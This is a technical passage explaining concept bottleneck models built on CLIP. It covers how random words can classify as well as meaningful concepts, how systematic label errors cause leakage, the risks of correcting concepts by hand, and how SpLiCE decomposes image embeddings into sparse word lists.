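The difference between the two scores is always one fifth of the difference between the two numbers in the image vector. The rule "cat if 'magistrate' scores higher than 'edict'" therefore makes the same decisions as the rule "cat if the first number is larger". The two scores also determine the whole vector. For example, its first number is 0.8 times the score for "magistrate" minus 0.6 times the score for "edict", all divided by 0.28. For the cat, this gives 0.96.

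With a weight of 5 on "magistrate" and −5 on "edict", the explanation for the cat would list contributions of 4.68 and −4.00, which sum to 0.68. The weights have to be large because the two words have similar embeddings, so their contributions mostly cancel. A penalty on large weights discourages such solutions, so in practice one list of words can classify better than another even if both span the space.

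LaBo restricts its weights further by passing them through a softmax, which makes them all positive. This limits the classifier less than it seems to, because negative weights can be made positive by adding the same amount to every class's weight for a concept. The addition raises all the class outputs equally, so the prediction doesn't change.

### Fewer words than dimensions

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how much a bottleneck loses when it has fewer concepts than the image vector has dimensions. They draw $K$ concept vectors at random and let the final layer approximate a given linear output $w\cdot f(x)+b$ as well as it can. The expected squared error is at most

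$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } K<d,$$

and zero for $K \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the image vectors along the direction in which they vary most. The formula has a simple geometric reason. On average, the space spanned by $K$ random directions contains a share $K/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the final layer can reproduce at least that part. With 256 random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, half of the squared length is missing.

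The loss of accuracy can be much smaller than the bound suggests. The bound covers the worst case, where the missing part of $w$ lies along the direction in which the images vary most. An error in the outputs also affects accuracy only if it changes which class scores highest.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already seen this pattern with real words in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They classified the birds in CUB using a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional embeddings. Each random concept was one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, random words did as well as descriptions from GPT-3. The accuracy of random words fell only a little with 256 concepts, but dropped sharply with 64.

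Yan and colleagues suggest that random words work because their text embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another. This seems inconsistent with CLIP's text embeddings lying in a narrow cone, where two captions have an average cosine of about 0.5. But recovering the image vector requires only enough different directions, not right angles. Another of their tests fits this explanation. Concepts that combined a colour with the word "wings", such as "red wings", did worse than random words when the list was long, presumably because each extra colour added little new information. They did better when the list was short, so meaning helps when there are few concepts.

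That 256 words do almost as well as 512 also suggests that image vectors don't fill all the dimensions they have. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, work out what happens if they all lie in a flat subspace with only $m$ dimensions. We can then write $f(x) = Uz$, where $z$ contains $m$ numbers and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. If the rows of $P$ are $K$ random concept vectors, the scores are $s = PUz$. As long as $K \ge m$, the matrix $PU$ almost certainly has rank $m$, and

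$$f(x) = U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\, s,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, the same construction as in the formula for recovering $f(x)$ from a full set of scores. If CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings lay in a subspace of 50 dimensions, 50 random directions would be enough to recover them exactly.

Real image vectors more plausibly lie near a curved surface. Schmalwasser and colleagues address this case with a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about when random projections preserve the distances between points. The number of random directions it requires grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of $d$. More strongly curved surfaces need more directions. But undoing the projection of a curved surface may take a non-linear classifier, and most bottlenecks have a linear final layer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will classify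 images well.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested linear final layers directly. They used CLIP's image encoder on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They replaced the concept vectors with random directions that didn't correspond to any words, and trained only the final layer. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the image vectors from the scores, and its error fell as they added directions.

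For comparison, they built post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM bottlenecks, whose concepts came from labelled photographs, ConceptNet or a language model. These were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random directions, so most of their accuracy would have been available without named concepts. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes.

### Random strings and Roman law

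Tapli and colleagues repeated the test with two lists that look like concept dictionaries. One contained words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "ecclesiastical", and the other contained 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "hkeeyhw". They used ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 backbone. The concept scores for training came from SAIL, a vision-language model that, like CLIP, compares image and text embeddings. Linear bottlenecks reached more than 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 88.0% with relevant concepts from GPT-3. A linear probe on the same backbone reached 91.3%.

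To make the concept list count, they put a non-linear step into the layer that predicts the scores:

$$\hat{s}(x) = W_2\,\max\!\big(0,\; W_1 f(x)\big).$$

Setting negative values to zero prevents the whole model from collapsing into one matrix. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet100 was roughly 25 points lower for random strings than for relevant concepts, and it varied more between training runs. The change also lowered accuracy for relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the final layer to imitate the linear probe's outputs, known as distillation, raised it to 85.6%.

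Even with the non-linear step, the final classifier is a linear classifier on $h(x) = \max(0, W_1 f(x))$, because the class outputs are $W_f W_2\, h(x)$ and these two matrices still collapse into one. This supports a weaker claim than Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the non-linear step forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The words matter because $W_1$ was trained to reproduce their scores, so a list whose scores are hard to predict from the image may leave $h(x)$ with less useful information. But the final layer can still combine the scores in any way that separates the classes.

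The size of the drop supports the same conclusion, since the random strings lose 25 points but still reach about 60% on a task where guessing would give 1%. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled bottlenecks need further tests for information that the concepts' names don't account for.

### Testing a concept list before training

Since accuracy is a poor guide to whether a list is relevant, Tapli and colleagues propose a measure that needs no trained bottleneck. For each image, they standardise the concept scores and keep the 100 highest, $z_1,\dots,z_{100}$. They turn these into shares and compute the entropy of the shares:

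$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy is 0 if one concept takes the whole share, and $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ if all 100 take equal shares. A relevant list should have a low entropy, because a few of its concepts should stand out in each picture. In a second version, they average the scores over all the images of a class before computing the shares, which measures whether a few concepts stand out for the class. The average entropies for single images were:

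| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, SAIL | CUB, CLIP | Places365, SAIL | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 | 3.077 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 | 4.505 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 | 4.566 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the measure separates relevant concepts from Roman law. On ImageNet100, the relevant list has an entropy of 3.66, equivalent to 39 equally weighted concepts, while the Roman law list's entropy is equivalent to 90. With CLIP, the two lists score almost the same on ImageNet100, and Roman law scores slightly better on birds (CUB) and scenes (Places365). Tapli and colleagues write that the measure separates relevant from irrelevant lists for all the models they tried, but the CLIP results don't support this. They chose SAIL because its scores are more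 spread out than CLIP's, though most published bottlenecks use CLIP.

They also tested whether the measure can clean up a list in which a quarter of the entries were random strings and the rest were bird attributes. When they deleted the entries whose removal lowered the entropy most, 17.9% of the deleted entries were random strings, compared with a reported 13.7% when they deleted entries at random. Random deletion should have given about 25%, so this is weak support for the measure.

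Even where the measure works, it shows only that some concepts stand out, not that they are in the image. A dictionary that scored only "boat" highly for a photo of an empty harbour would have very low entropy.

### Random words in prompts

Random words can also replace descriptions in zero-shot classification, though for a different reason. In 2022, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick proposed adding descriptions from GPT-3 to the class names, as in "a waffle, which has a round shape". Their method computes the CLIP score for each of a class's descriptions and takes the average:

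$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c} v\cdot t_{c,d},$$

where $D_c$ is the set of descriptions for class $c$ and $t_{c,d}$ is the embedding of the class name with description $d$. This seemed to offer an explanation as well, since one could see which descriptions scored highly.

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the GPT-3 descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). This random version, WaffleCLIP, averaged 58.57% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 58.56% for the GPT-3 descriptions and 57.34% for class names alone. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions were more accurate than WaffleCLIP by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

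WaffleCLIP has no layer that learns from labelled images, so it can't recover an image vector from the scores for its random words. It can still classify images because every prompt contains the class name. Roth and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to averaging over many versions of the prompt, which gives a more robust embedding of the class. Adding random noise directly to the text embeddings brought no benefit, so the variation has to come from the text. Using the best-fitting description for each class instead of the average lowered accuracy to slightly below that of class names alone, whereas we would expect it to help if CLIP were recognising the described features.

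But the content of the descriptions does affect CLIP's predictions. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole sets of descriptions between classes, accuracy fell to 55.03%, below the result for class names alone. The drop varied by dataset, from almost 10 points on satellite images to hardly anything on breeds of cats and dogs. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more of CLIP's predictions than random words did, even on datasets where random words were more accurate.

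Broad categories were a better source of meaning. Adding a category such as "food" or "breed" to the prompt raised plain CLIP's average accuracy to 58.96%, partly because it clarified ambiguous names such as "boxer". Combining random words, GPT-3 descriptions and broad categories gave an accuracy of 60.21%.

Roth and colleagues recommend WaffleCLIP as a check for new methods that use language models. If random text helps as much, the content of the descriptions can't have caused the improvement. Srivastava and colleagues mention the result in their work on random concepts, but point out that the setting is very different and doesn't address what passes through a bottleneck.

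### Information that the names don't account for

Researchers use the term leakage when a concept's score helps the classifier in ways unrelated to the concept's name. In the two-word example, all the information that separates cats from dogs is leakage, because neither photograph shows a magistrate or an edict.

Because of leakage, correcting concept scores by hand can lead the classifier to the wrong class. A user who sets both scores to 0, because neither thing is in the picture, removes all the information about the animal. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) summarises an earlier study that made such corrections on a large scale. A classifier trained on the true concept labels was about 97% accurate when given those labels. A classifier trained on CLIP's scores did very badly when given the true labels, with accuracy approaching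 0% in some cases. Part of this failure may be due to the size of the numbers, because CLIP scores vary within a narrow range and labels of 0 and 1 lie far outside it.

Yan and colleagues' results on CUB suggest leakage even with sensible concepts. People had labelled the photographs with 312 attributes, such as wing colour. A linear classifier identified 47.4% of the birds from these yes-or-no labels, but 52.6% from CLIP's scores for human-written attributes. CLIP's scores are unlikely to measure the attributes more accurately than people do, so they probably also reflect the species in other ways, although mistakes in the human labels could explain some of the difference. The gap isn't simply due to CLIP's scores being graded, since weighting the labels by the annotators' confidence lowered accuracy to 43.4%.

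Accurate concept scores don't rule out leakage either. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a bottleneck on synthetic pictures whose true concepts they knew, and it made no errors in recognising them. It still scored 0.56 on a leakage index where 0 means no leakage. A concept score can be on the correct side of the line between "striped" and "not striped" while its exact value reveals something else about the picture. A bottleneck can also get its concepts wrong without any leakage, so the two faults need separate tests.

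### What accuracy shows about the concepts

High accuracy shows that the scores contain enough information to tell the classes apart, but not that they measure what the concepts' names describe. Yang and colleagues checked this for LaBo by taking concepts with large weights in the classifier, showing people the ten images with the highest CLIP score for each, and asking which images the concept described. On average over the 11 datasets, people selected 14.1% of the images, though the low resolution of some pictures made the task harder. When Yang and colleagues instead picked concepts at random from GPT-3's phrases, people selected 22.5%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 85.7% to 85.1%. On ImageNet alone, LaBo's own selection did better by this measure too, so choosing concepts for accuracy doesn't always make them harder to recognise.

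Comparing two concept lists is informative only if they are the same length. On CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues obtained 52.0% accuracy with 170 concepts learned from labelled images and 60.0% with 527 concepts from CLIP's text encoder. They attribute the improvement to a more expressive set of concepts, but 527 random directions would also preserve more of the image vector than 170 would. Length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.7% to 83.3% with only 206 text concepts. Testing lists of random words, each as long as the text concept list it replaced, would have shown how much of each gain came from the concepts themselves.

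The choice of words affects accuracy more when the classifier can use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing bottlenecks at a fixed average number of concepts per class, such as five. In a 512-dimensional space, five random directions account on average for only about 1% of the squared length of a class's weight vector. But training can pick the five most useful directions from a long list, so the limit reduces leakage without eliminating it.

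A shortage of labelled images has a similar effect, because the classifier needs them to learn how to combine meaningless scores. With one labelled image per class, LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the linear probe. LaBo starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it, so its advantage comes from the text. LaBo's method of choosing phrases also beat a random choice from GPT-3's phrases by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by only 0.7 points with all the images.

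Even when a short list of concepts classifies images much better than random words, the concepts may be misnamed. Yan and colleagues correctly identified 60.3% of the birds in CUB using 32 concepts, far more than the same number of random words allows. Their method uses the class labels to learn 32 directions that separate the species, then names each direction after the nearest phrase from GPT-3. The accuracy shows that the phrases' embeddings point in useful directions. A phrase such as "black wingtips" could be useful because its score is higher for certain species, whether or not the wingtips are visible.

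## What happens to an explanation when CLIP's concept labels are systematically wrong?

If CLIP's labelling mistakes depend on what the pictures show, a concept detector trained on its labels learns the mistakes too. For example, if CLIP labels every harbour "boat", the detector will report boats in empty harbours, and explanations built on it will include those boats. The final classifier can still predict the classes almost perfectly, because it is trained on the detector's faulty scores. But a user who corrects the wrong concept by hand may turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Random mistakes do much less harm if there are enough labelled pictures for them to average out.

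### When do wrong labels average out?

In label-free bottlenecks and some others, CLIP only supplies surrogate labels, which are concept labels from a model instead of a person. A linear layer then learns to predict these labels from another network's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues derived the conditions under which this layer ends up the same as one trained on correct labels.

For one concept, let $c(x)$ be the true label of image $x$, $\tilde c(x)$ the surrogate label and $\hat c(x)$ the detector's score. The image has features $f_1(x), \dots, f_d(x)$. With squared error, or with the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, training reaches its minimum when the remaining errors have an average product of zero with every feature:

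$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\, f_j\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every } j.$$

A detector trained on the true labels would meet the same condition with $c$ in place of $\tilde c$. To see whether the surrogate-trained detector meets it as well, we can split its true error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - c)\, f_j\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\, f_j\big]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\, f_j\big].$$

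Only the last term remains, and it depends on the labels and the features but not on the detector. If it is zero for every feature, training on the surrogate labels gives the same result as training on the true ones, however many labels are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this condition error orthogonality. Most detectors have a constant term, which acts as a feature that always equals 1. For these detectors, the condition requires the errors to average zero and be uncorrelated with every feature.

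The derivation assumes a linear detector, fixed features and enough images to estimate the averages. It applies only roughly to label-free bottlenecks, because their training compares cubed scores.

### Labelling water as boats

An invented set of 400 photographs shows the difference between the two kinds of error. It has 100 each of boats on water, boats on trailers, empty harbours and streets. One image feature is 1 if a boat is visible and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for water, so a detector with these features could recognise boats perfectly.

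In the first case, the labels say "boat" whenever there is water, so all 100 empty harbours have a wrong label. In the second, 25 labels in each group are flipped at random, which again makes 100 wrong labels. Fitting a linear detector by least squares gives these scores:

| Photographs | True label | Score, "boat" added to all water | Score, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
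| Boat on a trailer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Empty harbour | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Street | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first detector adds 0.5 for a boat and 0.5 for water, so an empty harbour scores as high as a boat on a trailer. With a cut-off at 0.5, it reports a boat in every empty harbour. The second detector gives water no weight and sorts all 400 photographs correctly, although a quarter of its training labels were wrong.

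In the first case, the average product of the label error and the water feature is 100/400 = 0.25. In the second case it is 0, because among the photographs with water, 25 photographs of boats lost the boat label and 25 of empty harbours gained it, so the errors cancel. Adding more labels of the first kind would not help, since every new photograph of an empty harbour would be mislabelled in the same way.

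Strictly speaking, random flips don't meet the condition either. A photograph with a boat can only lose its label and one without a boat can only gain it, so the errors are correlated with the boat feature itself. This moves the scores closer together without changing what the detector responds to. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the average label for images with the true value $c$ becomes

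$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,c.$$

At 25% noise, the two averages are 0.75 and 0.25. At 40%, they are 0.6 and 0.4, so detecting the difference takes more images.

CLIP's mistakes are unlikely to be random in this sense. Its score for "tail" depended mostly on whether the picture showed a cat, and any good image network represents that information in its features.

### A test with known concepts

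Schmalwasser and colleagues tested their condition on Elements, a collection of artificial pictures of objects whose shape, colour and texture are known, such as a red striped square on a white background. They trained bottlenecks with concept labels from four sources: the true labels with 25% random noise, CLIP, a version of DINOv3 that can compare images with text, and the object detector Grounding DINO.

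They measured how often the detector's concept predictions were correct and how often the trained classifier chose the right class. They also replaced the trained classifier with one that applies the true rule, which defines each class by a particular combination of shape, colour and texture. That classifier can succeed only if the predicted concepts match their names.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on the true concepts | Trained classifier | True rule |
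|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The detector trained on noisy labels agreed with only 75% of them, as we would expect from a correct detector when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The detector trained on CLIP's labels agreed with slightly more of its labels but got only 56% of the true concepts right. The trained classifiers' accuracy was 0.99 to 1.00 in every row, so, as with random words, it does not reveal this difference.

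Grounding DINO labels 85% of concepts correctly, but applying the true rule to its labels barely beats guessing, which would give 0.03. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO seldom detected the concepts at all. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector that usually outputs "absent" is usually right, but it doesn't detect the combination of concepts that the rule requires.

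Small errors add up when a rule requires many concepts to hold at once. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid. A model with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one would reject 24% of the valid boards.

The Elements results don't measure how often CLIP mislabels photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to the gap between the natural images it was trained on and plain shapes on a white background, and the same gap may have affected CLIP and DINOv3. They therefore also examined 50 concepts on the bird photographs of CUB, where all three models' errors correlated significantly with the image features. So systematic errors also occur on real photographs, although the correlation doesn't show how much harm they do.

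The size of the correlation is a poor guide for choosing between models. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, but its concepts were by far the least useful under the true rule.

Correct labels don't guarantee a correct detector either, if they come from a different kind of picture. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a detector on correctly labelled abstract patterns, it was right about 98% of the concepts in those patterns but only 77% in the Elements pictures. The true rule then reached 21% accuracy, while the trained classifier still reached 100%. Even without concept labels for the new pictures, this problem is easier to notice than wrong labels are. They trained another classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart, and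 the detector's accuracy differed more between the sets when that classifier did better (correlation above 0.9).

### How harmless is random noise in practice?

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that random label errors can greatly reduce accuracy. They randomly flipped human concept labels in CUB, then trained an image network on the altered labels to detect the concepts. With 40% noise, accuracy on the concepts fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, and accuracy on the 200 bird species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%.

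The errors were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. At 40% noise, the detector was right about these only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. Rare concepts are probably at particular risk. CUB has about 4,800 training photographs, so at that noise level a concept present in 100 of them would keep 60 correct positive labels and gain 1,880 false ones. Averaging over enough examples would reveal the difference between photographs with and without the concept, but 100 examples are too few.

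The two studies are compatible because the derivation covers a linear layer on fixed features with plenty of data, while Park and colleagues used a whole network and a small dataset. Random noise can therefore be harmful, but more data reduces its effect. Adding more labels from the same model doesn't correct a systematic error.

### Labels from models and labels from experts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared bottlenecks trained on expert labels with ones that rely on models. They used three datasets:

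- Shapes3d contains computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts, such as "red wall". The task is to detect a red pill-shaped object.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "goatee". The task is to predict the person's gender.
- For the birds in CUB, they used 112 concepts, such as "striped wing". The task is to name the species.

All the bottlenecks for a dataset used the same concept list, so a long list couldn't make up for bad concepts.

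The models' labels varied greatly in quality. Precision is the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels it finds. On CUB, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall, while CLIP reached 53% precision and 58% recall. On Shapes3d, Grounding DINO had 18% precision, and CLIP had 32% precision and 30% recall. Debole and colleagues suspect the Shapes3d scores are low because the drawings are too unlike the models' training images, since the colours and shapes are surely familiar.

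They measured leakage by asking how well one can predict the class from concepts that should say little about it. They sorted the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they trained one classifier on the predicted values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the true values. If $g_\ell$ is the first classifier's lead over the second, the leakage is

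$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(g_\ell, 0),$$

where $Z$ scales the result so that it can't exceed 1.

Their disentanglement score measures whether each predicted concept carries information about only one true concept. They trained a model to recover the true concepts from the predicted ones. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of predicted concept $i$'s usefulness that concerns true concept $j$, the score for concept $i$ is

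$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

The score is 1 if the predicted concept is useful for only one true concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them.

Debole and colleagues report concept accuracy values as low as 0.17, which is hard to interpret on a scale where guessing normally gives 0.5. A follow-up by the same group, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), repeats the comparison and reports nearly identical class scores, along with the ordinary AUROC. The table takes the concept AUROC from the follow-up and the other columns from the first study. The CLIP rows are for the label-free bottleneck and the Grounding DINO rows are for VLG-CBM. The class score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

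| Dataset | Concept labels | Class F1 | Concept AUROC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Experts | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
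| CUB | Experts | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

CUB gives the fairest comparison because all three bottlenecks started from the same image network, whereas on the other two datasets the bottleneck with expert labels used a different network from the others. On CUB, the bottleneck trained with CLIP's labels identified species as accurately as the one with expert labels, although its concept scores were no better than chance. The image network had already learned to tell bird species apart, and 112 concept scores were evidently enough to pass that information on.

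The same row shows a weakness of the leakage measure. The measure counts only information beyond what the true concepts provide, and CUB's true concepts already identify the species very well. The value can therefore be as low as 0.01 even when a lot of information leaks. If the scores for "striped wing" and the other concepts are at chance and the predicted species is still right, the scores must carry information that the concept names don't describe.

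On CelebA, the predicted concepts contained more information about gender than the true ones did, even when the classifiers used all 39. CLIP-based bottlenecks mixed up "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" more than other concepts. "Goatee" in an explanation could therefore reflect signs that the person is a man, whether or not he has a beard.

Debole and colleagues also had LLaVA label the pictures. Of the three models, it labelled CelebA best, but the bottleneck trained on its labels had a leakage of 0.99. The prompt may have contributed, because it included the picture's class before the question about each concept. Given the class "male", a model can answer "no" to "wearing lipstick" without using the picture.

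The follow-up adds photographs of skin lesions, where wrong explanations could matter more. The AUROC for the concepts was 0.91 with expert labels, but 0.56 and 0.57 for the two bottlenecks based on CLIP.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Correcting a concept score by hand in order to correct the prediction is known as intervention.

With a linear final layer, changing concept $k$ from the predicted score $\hat c_k$ to the true value $c_k$ changes the output for class $y$ by

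$$W_{yk}\,(c_k - \hat c_k).$$

Correcting a concept's score helps only if the weight $W_{yk}$ matches the meaning of the concept's name. Suppose we use the faulty boat detector to tell harbours from streets, with "boat" as the only concept. Harbours score 0.75 or more and streets score 0.25, so training produces the rule "harbour if 'boat' is above 0.5", which is always right. For a harbour with no boats, a user sees that the "boat" score of 0.75 is wrong and sets it to 0. This changes the prediction from "harbour", which was correct, to "street".

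The user was right to remove the false boat, but the weight was on a score that meant "boat or water", so the correction also removed the evidence of water. If the bottleneck had also contained an accurate score for "water", training might have put the weight on that score instead, and correcting "boat" would have been harmless.

Skirzyński and colleagues define the value of intervention as accuracy after correction minus accuracy before it, so it is negative when correction lowers accuracy. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues found that badly detected concepts in a classifier for news articles with pictures leaked more information about the class than other concepts did. Correcting the concepts that most need it may therefore carry the greatest risk of lowering accuracy.

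Park and colleagues' experiment shows that faulty labels can also damage the final layer, which predicts species from concepts. They replaced every concept score with its true value, so any remaining mistakes had to come from that layer. After this correction, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy. With 20% noise in the training labels, accuracy was 95.7%, and with 40% it was only 53.1%, lower than the clean model's accuracy without any corrections. Models trained on noisy labels were also much more sensitive to users' mistakes when correcting concepts.

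Intervention can still work in bottlenecks that combine images and text. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), adjusting the scores of concepts labelled as present raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. On CUB, this corrected 61% of the wrong predictions but changed 10% of the right ones. Mild adjustments gave the best balance, perhaps because they keep the scores within the range the classifier was trained on. In one picture, a high score for "a sign that says barbershop" led to the prediction "barbershop", though no such sign was visible. Removing that concept's contribution to the class corrected the prediction. Removing a false concept is therefore safe when it caused the error, but not when its score reflected something else that is really in the image, and a user can't tell which is the case from the concept's name and score alone.

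People also have to notice which concepts are wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants and bottlenecks of six concepts, all learned from annotated data. In one of their two studies, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help and 81% when they saw only the model's prediction. When they also saw its concepts, they were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them, which isn't significantly different from 81%. But on emails that the model misclassified, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

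Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found benefits only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively changed them. They also found signs that wrongly detected concepts reduce people's trust in the model.

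## What do the words mean when an image vector is broken down into a text dictionary?

A word's weight in the breakdown measures how much its vector helps to rebuild the image's vector, given the other words in the dictionary and a preference for using only a few of them. A word can therefore get weight even if the thing it names isn't in the picture, and the word for a visible object may get none because a related word is used instead. The breakdown explains CLIP's embedding before any classifier uses it, so it doesn't need classes or labelled images.

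### How SpLiCE chooses its words

The best-known method is SpLiCE, which listed "protester" and "chimney" for the photograph of a person with a laptop. Usha Bhalla, Alex Oesterling and colleagues proposed it in 2024, in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They wanted a dictionary that covers whatever CLIP could have learned, so they collected the most frequent words and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M rather than asking a language model for concepts suited to one task. They removed near-duplicates until no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also removed any phrase whose embedding was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings. The final dictionary has 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases, such as "birthday party".

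SpLiCE centres the embeddings of both images and words. An image embedding $v$ and the embedding $t_k$ of word $k$ become

$$z = \frac{v-\mu_{\text{img}}}{\lVert v-\mu_{\text{img}}\rVert}, \qquad c_k = \frac{t_k-\mu_{\text{txt}}}{\lVert t_k-\mu_{\text{txt}}\rVert},$$

where $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is the average over COCO photographs and $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ the average over the dictionary. SpLiCE then looks for weights $w_k \ge 0$ that make the following as small as possible:

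$$\Big\lVert \sum_k w_k c_k - z \Big\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k w_k.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the image vector and the weighted sum of word vectors. The second adds a penalty for every unit of weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Penalising the number of words would be a more direct way to get a short list, but would make the best list much harder to find. Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda$ to around 0.2 or 0.3 for most datasets, which leaves 5 to 20 words per image.

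At the minimum, every weight satisfies

$$w_k = \max\Big(0,\; c_k\cdot\big(z - \textstyle\sum_{j\neq k} w_j c_j\big) - \lambda\Big).$$

The inner bracket is the part of the image vector that the other words leave unexplained. A word's weight is its dot product with that remainder, minus $\lambda$, or zero if the result is negative. A word's SpLiCE weight therefore depends on every other word in the list, while its CLIP score depends only on the word and the image.

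SpLiCE excludes negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even antonyms don't have opposite vectors. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, while exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Allowing negative weights brought the rebuilt vectors slightly closer to the originals, but the words matched human captions less well.

### When would the list describe the picture?

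Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which a short list of this kind exists and names the content of an image:

1. Each picture or text contains only a few concepts.
2. CLIP encodes those concepts and ignores everything else, such as the lighting, the camera's position or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embedding of a combination is the weighted sum of the vectors for its concepts.
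4. An image and a text with the same concepts get the same embedding.

The SpLiCE paper doesn't claim that these assumptions hold exactly. The modality gap violates the fourth, and centring the image and text vectors only makes their averages match. Some of the paper's results contradict the second, since SpLiCE describes one photograph with "macro shot" and another with "blackandwhite bw".

Their proof also uses a fifth condition, that a single word's embedding is the vector of the concept it names. Association violates this condition, because the vector for "boat" partly represents the harbours and lakes mentioned in captions alongside boats.

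They tested the third condition by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right. They then found the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings that was closest to the embedding of the combined picture. For ImageNet pictures, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the combined picture's embedding. For pairs of captions, the cosine was 0.88.

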